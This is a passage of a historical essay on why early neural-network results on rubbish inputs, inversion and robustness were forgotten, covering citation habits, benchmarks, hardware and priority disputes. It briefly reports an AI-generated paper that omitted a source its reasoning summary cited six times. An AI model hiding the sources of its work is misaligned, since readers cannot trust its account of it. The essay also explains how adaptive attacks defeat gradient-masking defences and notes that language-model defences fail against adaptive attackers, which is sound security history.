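Omissions can spread from paper to paper. *Theory of citing* (2011) models scientists who pick some recent papers, cite them, and copy some of their references, which is enough to make older papers fade from the literature. Under this process, a source that the recent papers omit stays uncited until somebody searches for it independently. Varga and colleagues ran into this problem in their work on gradient penalties.

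Copying citations can also bring a forgotten source back into use. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, which came a year after Mahendran and Vedaldi's paper, cites two of the same three early papers. Its authors may have found them independently, but it would have been easier to find them through the earlier paper's citations.

The table records only the earlier work that papers credited, and readers normally can't tell what else the authors knew. A large collection of AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 is a rare exception, because some of the papers came with summaries of the model's reasoning. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) compares several of these papers with their summaries. One paper, on the Vlasov–Maxwell equations of plasma physics, uses an idea close to earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. Its reasoning summary cites that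 work six times, but the finished paper never cites it. Human authors rarely leave such a record, so some of the six papers marked "None" in the table may have had authors who knew of earlier work.

### Changed vocabulary

In 2014, a researcher looking for earlier tests of networks on meaningless images would have had to guess the right search term. Lee wrote of "false positive" answers, Bromley and Denker of "rubbish", and Vasconcelos and his co-authors of "spurious inputs". Nguyen and colleagues called their examples "fooling images", and most researchers now say "out-of-distribution inputs". A keyword search for any one of these terms will miss most papers that use the others. "Rubbish" is an especially poor search term because it has many other everyday uses.

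The names of the methods changed as well. Negative training reappeared as outlier exposure. Network inversion is closely related to activation maximisation and feature visualisation. Thrun called his technique validity interval analysis, and its forward half is now called interval bound propagation.

The three papers in the table that kept the old vocabulary are also the only ones that credited the earlier work. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote of "inverting" representations, Weiss and colleagues of "extracting" automata, and Goodfellow and colleagues of a "rubbish class". The other six used newer terms, such as "adversarial examples", "fooled", "distilling" and "outlier exposure".

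Nine papers is a small sample, and causation could run in either direction. Authors who search for the old term find the old papers, but those who have already read the papers are also likely to adopt the term. Varga and colleagues called their method gradient regularisation instead of double backpropagation and found the earlier versions late, which suggests that a difference in vocabulary at least slows a search.

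Later surveys can make the gap permanent if they search only for modern terms, as Tekeste and colleagues did.

A shared vocabulary would not always have led researchers to earlier work in time. Linden and Kindermann used the same word for inversion as Williams but still found his paper too late.

### Old proceedings, page limits and reviewers

Much of the early work appeared in conference proceedings that libraries held only on paper. Scanned papers can't be searched until someone converts the page images to text, and Bollmann and Elliott found files without any such text even in the well-kept ACL archive. Nguyen and Eger noticed that Semantic Scholar, a search engine that also records who cites whom, makes more mistakes with older publications. Someone who follows citation links through such a database will sometimes miss a reference that appears in the printed paper.

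However, access was improving before deep learning took off. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Verstak and others in which 28% of the references in computer science papers from 2013 were at least ten years old, a share 39% higher than in 1990. Verstak's group attributed the increase to the web and services such as Google Scholar. Most of the relevant early papers had also appeared in well-known venues. The papers by Thrun and by Craven and Shavlik came out at NIPS (now NeurIPS), already a leading machine learning conference. Missing scans might explain why a researcher overlooked a GMD report or a thesis from Kent, but not why so many overlooked the NIPS papers.

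Page limits are an even weaker explanation. The ACL conference restricted the space for references in 2011 and from 2013 to 2015, but the average number of references in its papers rose during those years, so Bollmann and Elliott doubted that the limits had much effect. Early connectionists had far less room to credit their predecessors than modern authors do. The average reference list at NeurIPS grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to about 61 in 2022, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

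The kind of publication matters more. In Bollmann and Elliott's sample, conference papers cited two to four works at least 15 years old, while articles in the journal *Computational Linguistics* cited as many as 17 on average in 2017. Journal articles are longer, and their authors have more time to revise them. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where deadlines leave less time to look for older papers.

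Reviewers may also discourage old references. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) analysed 6,473 ICLR submissions from 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty separately. Papers with older references received lower scores for empirical novelty, but their scores for technical novelty did not differ meaningfully. An author who knew this might well cut older references. But the study reports only a correlation, and papers on less active topics naturally cite older work, so the reviewers may have been reacting to the topic instead of the dates.

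## Benchmarks as a cause

Changed vocabulary and badly scanned proceedings make old papers hard to find, and benchmarks may also remove the reason to look for them. If reviewers judge papers mainly by accuracy on a shared test, authors gain little from learning how earlier networks handled inputs the test leaves out.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. The argument that benchmarks cause forgetting runs as follows:

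1. Researchers rank methods by one score on a shared evaluation set.
2. A useful property, such as the ability to reject rubbish inputs, does not raise that score.
3. Papers about the property become harder to publish, and fewer people study it.
4. Newcomers learn from papers and software that leave the property out, until few of them know what earlier researchers found.

Researchers can stop working on a subject for years and still know where to find its results, so unpopularity alone doesn't show that the results were forgotten. The argument therefore needs evidence for step 4 as well as the other steps.

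### What a closed-set score leaves out

Suppose two digit readers are scored on a closed-set test of 10,000 digits. Reader A misreads 100 and reader B misreads 120, so A ranks first. A post office can have a clerk check the reader's 300 least confident answers. For B, those include 110 of its 120 mistakes, so 10 remain. A is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers, so the clerk catches only about three of them and about 97 remain. The post office should therefore buy B, even though it ranks lower on the test.

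Scoring by accuracy also penalises rejection. A network that declines to answer scores nothing, while one that guesses at random among ten digits is right a tenth of the time, so anyone competing on accuracy can expect to score higher with the reject option switched off. In the tests by Vasconcelos, the RBF network rejected many more letters than the standard network but recognised fewer digits. A closed-set test contains no letters, so it would show only the lower digit recognition.

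### How rejection dropped out of the reports

People who built postal and cheque readers had to report both error and rejection rates. The zip-code papers of 1988 and 1989 gave both for digits, and Vasconcelos still printed tables of digit error against digit rejection for most of the networks he tested.

The 1998 LeNet-5 paper, which made MNIST famous, reported raw error rates and also compared several classifiers by the share of test digits they had to reject to bring the error down to 0.5%. Improved versions of one network did better on this measure than the original, although their raw accuracy was identical. But the public list of MNIST results had a column for the test error rate and none for rejection. The ImageNet contest later counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a network's five best guesses. Every test photograph belonged to one of the 1,000 classes, and declining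 to answer earned no credit.

The change in reporting therefore seems to have happened between 1998 and 2012, but the reason for it is less certain. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe a close parallel in learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show which method learns from little data. Early machine learning papers often included these curves, but tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced them. Error-rejection curves also plot accuracy against a second quantity, and they may well have disappeared for the same reason.

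A change of users could have had the same effect. Banks lose money when a machine misreads a cheque, which gives them a reason to care about rejection that a researcher testing a new learning algorithm on MNIST lacks. People who had cheques in mind did continue to work on rejection. Wang's 2013 master's thesis at Concordia University in Montreal, *Two Novel Learning-Based Criteria and Methods Based on Multiple Classifiers*, treated reliability as equally important as accuracy and noted that most studies pursued the recognition rate. Wang's best combination of classifiers rejected 4.09% of the MNIST digits and made no errors on the rest. The rejection rate is fragile, since the single most confident mistake determines how many digits the system must reject. Some deep learning researchers forgot about rejection, but the thesis shows that the older way of reporting results was still in use on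 MNIST a year before Nguyen and colleagues published their fooling images.

The best evidence for step 4 is the Caffe version of LeNet, which Nguyen and colleagues tested. It left out LeNet-5's RBF units and rubbish class. Its programmers probably wanted a simpler network, and the simplification lost little or no accuracy on MNIST. Anyone who learned about LeNet from that code would not have learned that LeNet's designers had considered rubbish inputs.

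There is also evidence that researchers did not routinely test rejection in earlier work. Vasconcelos wrote in 1995 that, until recently, people had judged neural networks mainly by training time, by what they could represent and, above all, by how well they generalised to similar patterns. Interest in abnormal inputs was still new. Outside postal and bank applications, testing rejection was hardly an established practice, so benchmarks could not have done much to end it.

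### Studies of benchmark culture

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government. They also counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 that appeared at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. In their account, good benchmark results gradually replaced theoretical novelty as the usual requirement for publishing at the main conferences. After 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied while the number on other methods stayed level. They call this a monoculture because a constant output in a growing field means a shrinking share.

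Output on the other methods stayed level, which also means that people kept working on them, so "monoculture" is a little strong. The counts cover families of methods, not properties such as robustness, and the claim about causes has to rest on the interviews and history. Koch and Peterson themselves give much of the credit to graphics processors, large datasets and technology companies' money. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarks and deep learning strengthened each other. Large networks scored well on accuracy, and they became harder to judge by anything else because nobody could easily see how they worked. The rule extraction methods of the 1990s had been an attempt to provide another way to judge networks.

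Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers concentrate on the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and the data they use. For each of 133 tasks, such as face recognition, they computed a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is their average use, the coefficient is

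G = n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient, G, measures how unevenly papers on a task use datasets. It is 0 if they use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if papers use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each, G is 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task's literature, Koch and colleagues estimated that G had risen by 0.113 since 2015, with a smaller rise in language processing.

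They also found that researchers often borrow datasets from other tasks. In more than half of the computer vision tasks, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 71.9% of use. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used data made for image generation. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses. A borrowed dataset keeps its omissions, so if the original contained no rubbish inputs, the new test won't either.

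Koch and colleagues said that some concentration is healthy, because a community has to agree on a test before it can compare results, and large datasets are expensive to make. Their study is limited as evidence about the forgotten results, because it covers datasets and contains little information about which properties researchers measured on them. Its data also begin in 2015, after the best-known papers on adversarial examples and fooling images had appeared.

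*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines what researchers say they value. It covers the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and noted every quality the text presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%.

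This supports step 1, since nearly every influential paper presents its performance as a merit. It gives less support to step 2, because a paper can emphasize both performance and robustness. The 88% figure for building on past work suggests that authors want to be seen to build on earlier research, but they can do that by citing last year's paper as well as one from 1991. Birhane and colleagues deliberately sampled highly cited papers, so their results show what the field rewarded rather than what the average author wrote.

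In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Denton and colleagues object to how researchers interpret benchmark scores. Researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of general abilities such as understanding images, although any dataset is finite and specific. Once people read an ImageNet score as a measure of vision in general, they no longer see a property that ImageNet does not test as a gap. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found a similar weakness in language model benchmarks, only about half of which came with an argument that they measure what they should.

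Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the causal argument in *Position*. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and became useful for another. For instance, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. They argue that ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. Their main example is machine translation. Researchers tried neural networks for it in 1997, but statistical methods had already been tuned for years and won on the benchmarks until about 2014. Anyone with a new idea had to redo all of that tuning before the comparison was fair.

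Lotfi and colleagues concede the objection that nobody can observe the discoveries a field failed to make, so the loss is impossible to check. They compare their position to conservation biology, where people protect species without knowing which will prove useful. There is a better answer for neural network robustness. The early results are in print, so we can see which ones later researchers dropped and whether a benchmark would have rewarded them.

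Benchmarks explain why rejection was forgotten better than they explain forgetting in general. Closed-set tests do not measure rejection or the fidelity of extracted rules, and the deep learning researchers who returned to these topics mostly overlooked the early work. But researchers also lost track of double backpropagation, a method for improving accuracy on new examples, which benchmarks do measure. Network inversion does not improve test scores, yet Mahendran and Vedaldi fully credited the earlier work when they revived it.

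### What shared tests made possible

Before benchmarks, AI researchers had few ways to settle an argument. In 1985, Allen Sears, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed to fund speech recognition through contests. Teams would compete on recordings they had not seen and share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, and the next year it won clearly. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering". The score was crude, because it weighted trivial and important words equally, but Koch and Peterson note that it settled a question that years of debate had not.

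Other parts of the field soon had shared data too. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht write that a graduate student named David Aha put several datasets online in what became the UCI repository, and that researchers began to rank algorithms by their results on held-out examples.

The early work on rejection had no shared benchmark. Lee tested classifiers on random shapes, Vasconcelos tested them on handwritten letters, and their digits came from different sources. Nobody could rank the remedies, which made it harder to build on any of them. A shared set of rubbish inputs in 1991 might have done more to preserve the results than better citation.

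Benchmarks also brought neural networks back into favor. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a benchmark everybody understood changed people's minds. He thinks that without ImageNet, the change might have come many years later or not at all. Researchers would then have had no large networks to fool in 2013, and nobody would have rediscovered the early findings.

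Hardt's more recent book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, goes further. On its page about the book, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should keep the test set hidden, because if they repeatedly check their results against it, they will eventually fit its quirks. Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, and benchmarking worked anyway. When Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet test photographs in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones.

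This is good evidence that leaderboards rank models correctly by accuracy. It does not address the complaint about rejection, because the new photographs also belonged to the 1,000 classes.

### Defences that passed the wrong test

Research on adversarial examples was explicitly about robustness, and every paper measured it, but the measurements were repeatedly wrong because of how robustness is defined. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. Any error makes the result too high. A good score may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and the people who built the defence usually choose the attack.

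Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the network sees it. A small change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the input gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the image unchanged, and the defence appears perfect. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. Moving a pixel by 0.1 moves its rounded value by exactly 0.1, so the attack shifts the weighted sum of the 784-input unit by 7.84, the same amount as with no defence. Attacks designed for a particular defence are called adaptive attacks.

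In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used adaptive attacks to defeat ten published detectors of adversarial examples. Some of the detectors used negative training, in which an extra class or a second network learned to recognise adversarial examples. An attack that searched for a change to fool the classifier and the detector together defeated them, much as newly evolved images had defeated the retrained digit networks of Nguyen and colleagues. Another detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST benchmark, where the border pixels are nearly always black and the usual attacks altered them.

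The following year, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR had just accepted. Seven depended on gradients that were useless to an ordinary attack, as in the rounding example. Adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one in part. Biggio and colleagues had encountered the same problem with PDF files in 2013 and published a way around it.

In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences. The developers of these defences had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, so forgetting is a poor explanation this time. They knew the principle but did not attack their own work hard enough. Researchers who break their own defence before publication can no longer present it as a success, which discourages them from looking for flaws. Defences for language models have likewise since passed the tests their developers chose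 but failed against attackers who adapted.

RobustBench, a leaderboard that Francesco Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, tests every model with the same combination of four attacks and the same limit on how far each image may change, so developers no longer choose the attacks. It also excludes defences that are likely to confuse the attacks, such as those with zero gradients or random behaviour. Tekeste and colleagues call it a milestone in standardising such tests, but still advise researchers to add adaptive attacks. This advice is sound because any fixed set of attacks is itself a benchmark, and a defence can do well on it by resisting only those attacks.

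RobustBench has kept attention on adversarial robustness, but its scores are closed-set, since every image it uses belongs to one of the classes. A network could lead a closed-set ranking and still classify a paw print as a 3. Tekeste and colleagues also define adversarial robustness narrowly, as giving correct outputs despite malicious changes, which excludes natural shifts in the data. Other suites, such as OpenOOD (2022), do cover unfamiliar inputs. OpenOOD tests whether a detector scores familiar inputs higher than unfamiliar ones, which provides the common measure that Lee and Vasconcelos lacked.

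## Changes of people, hardware and scale, and whether forgetting did harm

OpenOOD appeared 27 years after Vasconcelos finished his thesis, and for about half of that time few machine learning researchers trained neural networks. Over a gap that long, researchers could have forgotten earlier work even if everyone had cited carefully and tested rejection.

### Where the people went

When researchers leave a field, they stop passing on what they learned but never wrote down. In 1995, a student using the neural network simulator SNNS could pick a menu command to search for an input that a digit-recognition network would classify as an 8, and see the search end on a pattern of speckles. After a few such runs, nobody would have expected every input that a network classifies as an 8 to look like an 8. A student who learned support vector machines in 2003 didn't have this experience, so they couldn't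 pass it on to the people who took up deep learning in 2012.

*Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) suggests that a history of AI written in the early 2000s would have given more space to support vector machines, Bayesian methods, decision trees and evolutionary computation, because these drove many of the successful applications of the time. This is one participant's judgement of how far attention had shifted, not a count of papers. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group developed LSTM, a widely used recurrent network.

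The software changed as well. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), LISP and Prolog, two programming languages suited to logic, dominated AI until the mid-1990s. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either, so most connectionists used lower-level languages such as C++. Better software for neural networks arrived in the 2000s, with Lush and then Torch. Vasconcelos had run most of his experiments on the Rochester Connectionist Simulator, on a Sun workstation. Anyone repeating them in 2014 would probably have had to reimplement them from the text of the thesis.

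But the break was less complete than this account suggests. Yann LeCun and Léon Bottou, who wrote Lush, had both worked on LeNet-5, which had a rubbish class. Geoffrey Hinton also stayed in the field. If forgetting came mainly from a change of people, veterans should have remembered the early results that newcomers missed. But Frosst and Hinton did not cite TREPAN in 2017, and Mahendran and Vedaldi, who belong to a later generation, found three early papers on inversion.

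Some research on rubbish inputs had also reached a different audience before neural networks went out of favour. Vasconcelos presented his work at a 1994 workshop on novelty detection and system monitoring, and his thesis describes other people's detectors for faults in helicopter gearboxes and an industrial distillation column. An engineer who monitors a gearbox faces the same problem, because they need to know when a reading resembles nothing in the training data. But a deep learning researcher in 2014 was unlikely to look for tests of image classifiers in papers on fault detection.

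### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's essay puts more weight on machines. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. One of her examples is the programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837 but never built, partly because he had difficulty making parts precise enough. His designs did not lead directly to modern computers. Engineers rediscovered ideas such as conditional branching about a century later, when they had the electronics to show that these ideas worked.

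Hooker thinks that neural networks lost decades in the same way. Most of the work in running a network is matrix multiplication, which consists of many small calculations that can be done at the same time. Ordinary processors were poorly suited to this work because they handle instructions largely one after another and fetch their data through a narrow channel. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but there was no consumer market to pay for their development. Graphics processors, which people bought for video games, suited the task. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

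This is a persuasive explanation of why deep learning arrived late, but it explains much less about the forgotten results, most of which needed very little computing. Testing a trained network on random noise takes one forward pass per pattern, and anyone with a desktop computer could have repeated the inversion experiments in 2005. Hardware helps explain why few people had a network worth testing then, but people who had one in 2014 still overlooked the earlier tests.

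RBF units might seem a better candidate, since they resisted rubbish inputs and then almost disappeared. Hooker gives a modern example of a design that loses the lottery, the capsule network, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics processors. RBF units do not have this problem. The squared distance between an input x and a centre c is

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·c + ‖c‖²

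Most of the computation is in x·c, an ordinary weighted sum that a graphics processor can compute for many units at once. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that their robust deep RBF networks fitted the training data poorly, which is a more likely reason for the units' disappearance.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Others think the hardware lottery depends less on luck, or does less harm, than its name implies. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware by developing algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available, which helps create a market for those machines. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says the effect has benefits as well as harms, because concentrating on what existing machines do well can speed up progress.

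### Whether small networks were evidence

A third explanation is that later researchers had little to forget, because experiments on tiny networks were not evidence about large ones. Vasconcelos's digit reader had 31,520 weights (384 × 80 + 80 × 10), not counting thresholds. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, nearly 2,000 times as many, and about 400 times as many inputs. On this view, the early findings were only hypotheses about networks like AlexNet, and researchers had to establish them again at that scale.

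LeCun defended a general version of this view in a ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*. He said that having an idea is very different from getting it to work on a toy problem, then getting it to work on a real problem, then explaining why it works, and then putting it to use.

There were good reasons to expect large networks to behave differently. With ten classes, much of the input space may lie beyond the outermost class boundaries, where training does nothing to limit confidence, while a network with 1,000 classes has more neighbours around each class to limit its region. Results did change with scale. Evolved noise was less effective against AlexNet than against digit classifiers, and negative training worked better on the object classifier.

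But Vasconcelos also explained why his network failed. He argued that ordinary training leaves each class's region open on the side away from the other classes. This explanation does not depend on the network's size, so anyone who accepted it would have predicted that a large network trained the same way would also accept some meaningless images, as AlexNet did.

Differences in scale are a good reason to repeat an old experiment, but they don't justify leaving it out of the references. A researcher who knew the small-network result in 2014 could have asked which parts of it also held in a large network, a more precise question than whether large networks can be fooled at all.

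### The objection to looking for precursors

Some historians would object to the whole comparison. In the 1960s the French historian and philosopher of science Georges Canguilhem criticised the search for precursors. Historians who know how a science developed can take an old text out of its own debates and restate it in modern terms, which partly creates the resemblance they then find.

One test case is Schmidhuber's description of the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805, as a neural network with two layers. The mathematics supports this description. Least squares chooses weights wᵢ so that the sums Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ come as close as possible to the known answers, measured by squared error, and a network with no hidden layer and no curve f solves the same problem. Schmidhuber even compares Carl Friedrich Gauss's prediction of where the dwarf planet Ceres would reappear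 in 1801 with ChatGPT's prediction of the next element of a sequence.

Gauss, however, was using least squares to try to find a dwarf planet, decades before anyone had seen a nerve cell under a microscope. Neural network research shares his method, but his question and finding were different, so least squares is not an early discovery of what neural networks can do. Schmidhuber concludes from the same dates that neural networks came out of mathematics and engineering and owe little to the brain.

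The objection also helps explain why histories disagree about backpropagation. Hooker dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. Schmidhuber dates it to 1970, with a precursor in 1960 and an application to neural networks in 1982. The dates differ partly because the same people published more than once, and partly because "backpropagation" can mean a calculation in control theory, a general algorithm for computing derivatives, or a way to train a network.

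Canguilhem's objection partly applies to the robustness cases. Using the term "negative training" for both the random dots of 1989 and the web photographs of 2019 makes them look more alike than they were. Hwang's search for points near a boundary resembles an attack only to readers who already know about adversarial attacks.

The older findings on rubbish inputs are much easier to relate to modern ones. Vasconcelos described Linden and Kindermann's result as showing that a multilayer perceptron "can classify with high confidence patterns with completely random characteristics". That description also fits the digit experiments of 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the connection to the rubbish class at the time.

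### Schmidhuber's priority claims

Even when a new result really does resemble an older one, researchers can still disagree about who deserves the credit. Schmidhuber has argued about this for years with some of the best-known people in deep learning. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, his 2015 response to a review by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, he urged machine learning researchers to adopt the honour code of mathematicians. Under that code, someone who reinvents a known result and finds out only later must then say so.

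In 2020 Jürgen Schmidhuber objected to a prize that, in his reading, honoured Hinton partly for inventing backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports Hinton's reply that he had never claimed the invention, that Rumelhart had reached it independently long after people in other fields, and that "when we first published we did not know the history". Hinton did claim credit for showing that the method could learn interesting internal representations. His account supports the view that Rumelhart's group rediscovered backpropagation, although he was speaking 34 years after the 1986 paper and about his own reputation.

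One of Schmidhuber's strongest claims concerns the transformer. In March 1991 he described a slow network that computes changes to the weights of a fast one. In today's terms, the slow network produces a key k and a value v at each step and adds their product, vkᵀ, to the fast weights W. If the fast weights start at zero, passing a query q through the fast network gives

Wq = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

This adds up the stored values, each weighted by how closely its key matches the query. If the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their values are 3 and 5, and the query is (0.8, 0.2), the result is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4. A linear transformer without normalisation does exactly the same calculation, as Schmidhuber and two co-authors showed formally in 2021. The 2017 transformer first rescales the matches and passes them through a softmax, which gives about 3.8 here.

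*Five Months in Munich*, a June 2026 newsletter by akmaier, accepts this equivalence but credits the 2017 researchers with combining attention, training methods and hardware-friendly calculations in a way that worked on real text. It makes a similar point about distillation. Another 1991 report from Schmidhuber's group described compressing a teacher network into a student, a precursor of the technique that Frosst and Hinton used for their soft trees, but later researchers added a great deal.

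LeCun thinks such claims reward the wrong contribution. He told ZDNET that "flag-planting", or writing down an idea without experiments or theory, is easy, and that giving all the credit to the first person with the idea is "ridiculous". Schmidhuber denied wanting this. His rule is that the inventor of a method gets credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it.

DEV Community recounts that in March 2026 Schmidhuber argued that JEPA, LeCun's 2022 design for learning to predict the world, was essentially identical to a system Schmidhuber and a colleague had published in 1992. Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces LeCun's mocking reply that he had written down f(x) = 0 in high school and had therefore invented everything, since every theory is a special case of that equation. Like Canguilhem, LeCun was objecting that a sufficiently general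 description makes almost any two ideas look alike. The warning is fair, but it doesn't refute the claim about linear transformers, where the equations match term by term.

The dispute became harsher in 2024, when John Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics. In a post that Ciavarella copied to an online forum, Schmidhuber called it a prize for plagiarism. He accused the winners of republishing methods that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Shun-ichi Amari had developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He allowed that the original omissions may have been unintentional, but argued that they became deliberate when later surveys also left the inventors out. That inference is too quick, since a missing citation does not show what the writer knew or intended. Stephen Grossberg, another neural network pioneer, also disputed the credit in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent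 Nobel Prizes*, and wrote that he had been too busy building up the field to fight for priority.

Schmidhuber's histories prominently feature his own group, a conflict of interest he acknowledges. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), for example, traces the current interest in self-improving AI back to his own diploma thesis. The people he criticises also have an interest, because they stand to lose credit. Readers can check his publication dates and equations without trusting either side. But even correct dates establish only who published first, not whether later researchers would have worked differently if they had known about the earlier work.

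### What the forgetting cost

Forgetting is most likely to have done real harm in the case of Vasconcelos's warning that negative training depends on which negative examples a researcher chooses. A reader of Vasconcelos's thesis could have predicted that new fooling images would still defeat the digit reader that Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly retrained in 2014. The thesis also has a chapter on combining negative training with repeated adjustments while a network is in use, an approach similar to the 2014 procedure.

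The warning also suggests a better test, which is to train a network to reject one kind of rubbish and then try it on a different kind, such as noise or handwritten letters. Nguyen and colleagues mainly tested their retrained networks on new images from the same kind of generator. Hendrycks and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar kinds of outlier in 2019, so wider knowledge of the warning might have brought this test forward by up to five years.

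Vasconcelos thought that a practical remedy should use only examples of the real classes. One of his designs, from 1993, gives each class a "guard unit" whose weights w are the average of that class's training images. When the network assigns an image x to the class, the guard accepts the answer only if

x·w ≥ w·w − ρ

where ρ sets the tolerance. Suppose images have three pixels and the average for a class is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). Then w·w is 1.46, and with a tolerance of 0.36 an image needs a score of at least 1.1. The image (1, 1, 0) scores 1.7 and passes, while (0, 0, 1) scores 0.1 and fails. But (1, 1, 1) scores 1.8, so an image with every pixel on would get past every guard of this kind. A second version avoids this problem by measuring the distance from the average image.

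Guard units would have been an easy comparison to add to the digit experiments of 2014, although an evolutionary search that also rewarded images for passing the guards might have defeated them. Vasconcelos's diagnosis carried over to large networks, but guard units would have been nearly useless on photographs, because the average of 1,300 pictures of dogs in different poses is a blur and few individual pictures are close to it.

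Taking the warning too seriously could also have done harm. A reader who concluded that negative examples were not worth pursuing might never have tried the retraining that worked on the object classifier, or outlier exposure five years later.

The other cases allow only rough estimates of the loss:

| Earlier result | Later work | What knowing the result could have changed | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
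| Network inversion, 1986–1999 | Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | They could have reused the algorithm and the known warning about starting points | Small |
| Confident answers to rubbish, 1989–1995 | Nguyen and colleagues, 2014 | They could have expected unrecognisable images and tested LeNet-5 with its RBF units | Moderate |
| Searches near class boundaries, 1989–1990 | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Very little, since nobody had measured how close ordinary images were to a boundary | Very small |
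| Gradient searches that stall, 2013 | Defences accepted at ICLR in 2018 | Developers could have checked whether useless gradients explained their results | Possibly large |
| Double backpropagation, 1991 | Varga and colleagues, 2017 | They could have started from the existing method | Small |
| TREPAN, 1996 | Frosst and Hinton, 2017 | They could have reported fidelity and compared their tree with one that is easier to read | Moderate |
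| Validity interval analysis, 1995 | Wurm, 2025 | Wurm could have compared the new results with an existing way to verify rules | Small |

The estimate for the 2018 defences is especially uncertain, because the developers whose defences failed in 2020 already knew about adaptive attacks.

Linden and Kindermann published on rubbish inputs 25 years before Nguyen and colleagues, but for most of that time few people relied on neural networks. Many of those who did used them to read postcodes and cheques, and some of these users had helped publish the early findings. Large image classifiers came into wide use only after 2012, so the delay in warning people mattered most for about two years. Misplaced credit lasted longer and was unfair to the people who lost it, though it did not change what anyone knew about how networks behave.

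Repeating the work also had benefits. Nguyen and colleagues unintentionally confirmed the old result on much larger networks. Most of this benefit came from repeating the experiment at scale, which they could also have done after reading the thesis. Ross and Doshi-Velez knew that double backpropagation was an old idea and still tested it against attacks that its inventors had not considered.

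## Rediscovery within interpretability and alignment research

Ross and Doshi-Velez went back 26 years for double backpropagation. In alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, many of the disputed precedents are less than ten years old, so a gap between generations of researchers can't explain why they were overlooked. The disputes centre on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Academic researchers had already worked on this subject for years when, from about 2020, growing numbers of people worried about dangerous AI took it up.

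### Casper's charge and the replies

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* on the Alignment Forum in 2023. He argued that safety-minded interpretability researchers were a small, closely connected group who had reinvented or renamed work from outside it. He had often heard them advise newcomers to start projects and not spend much time on the literature. His examples included:

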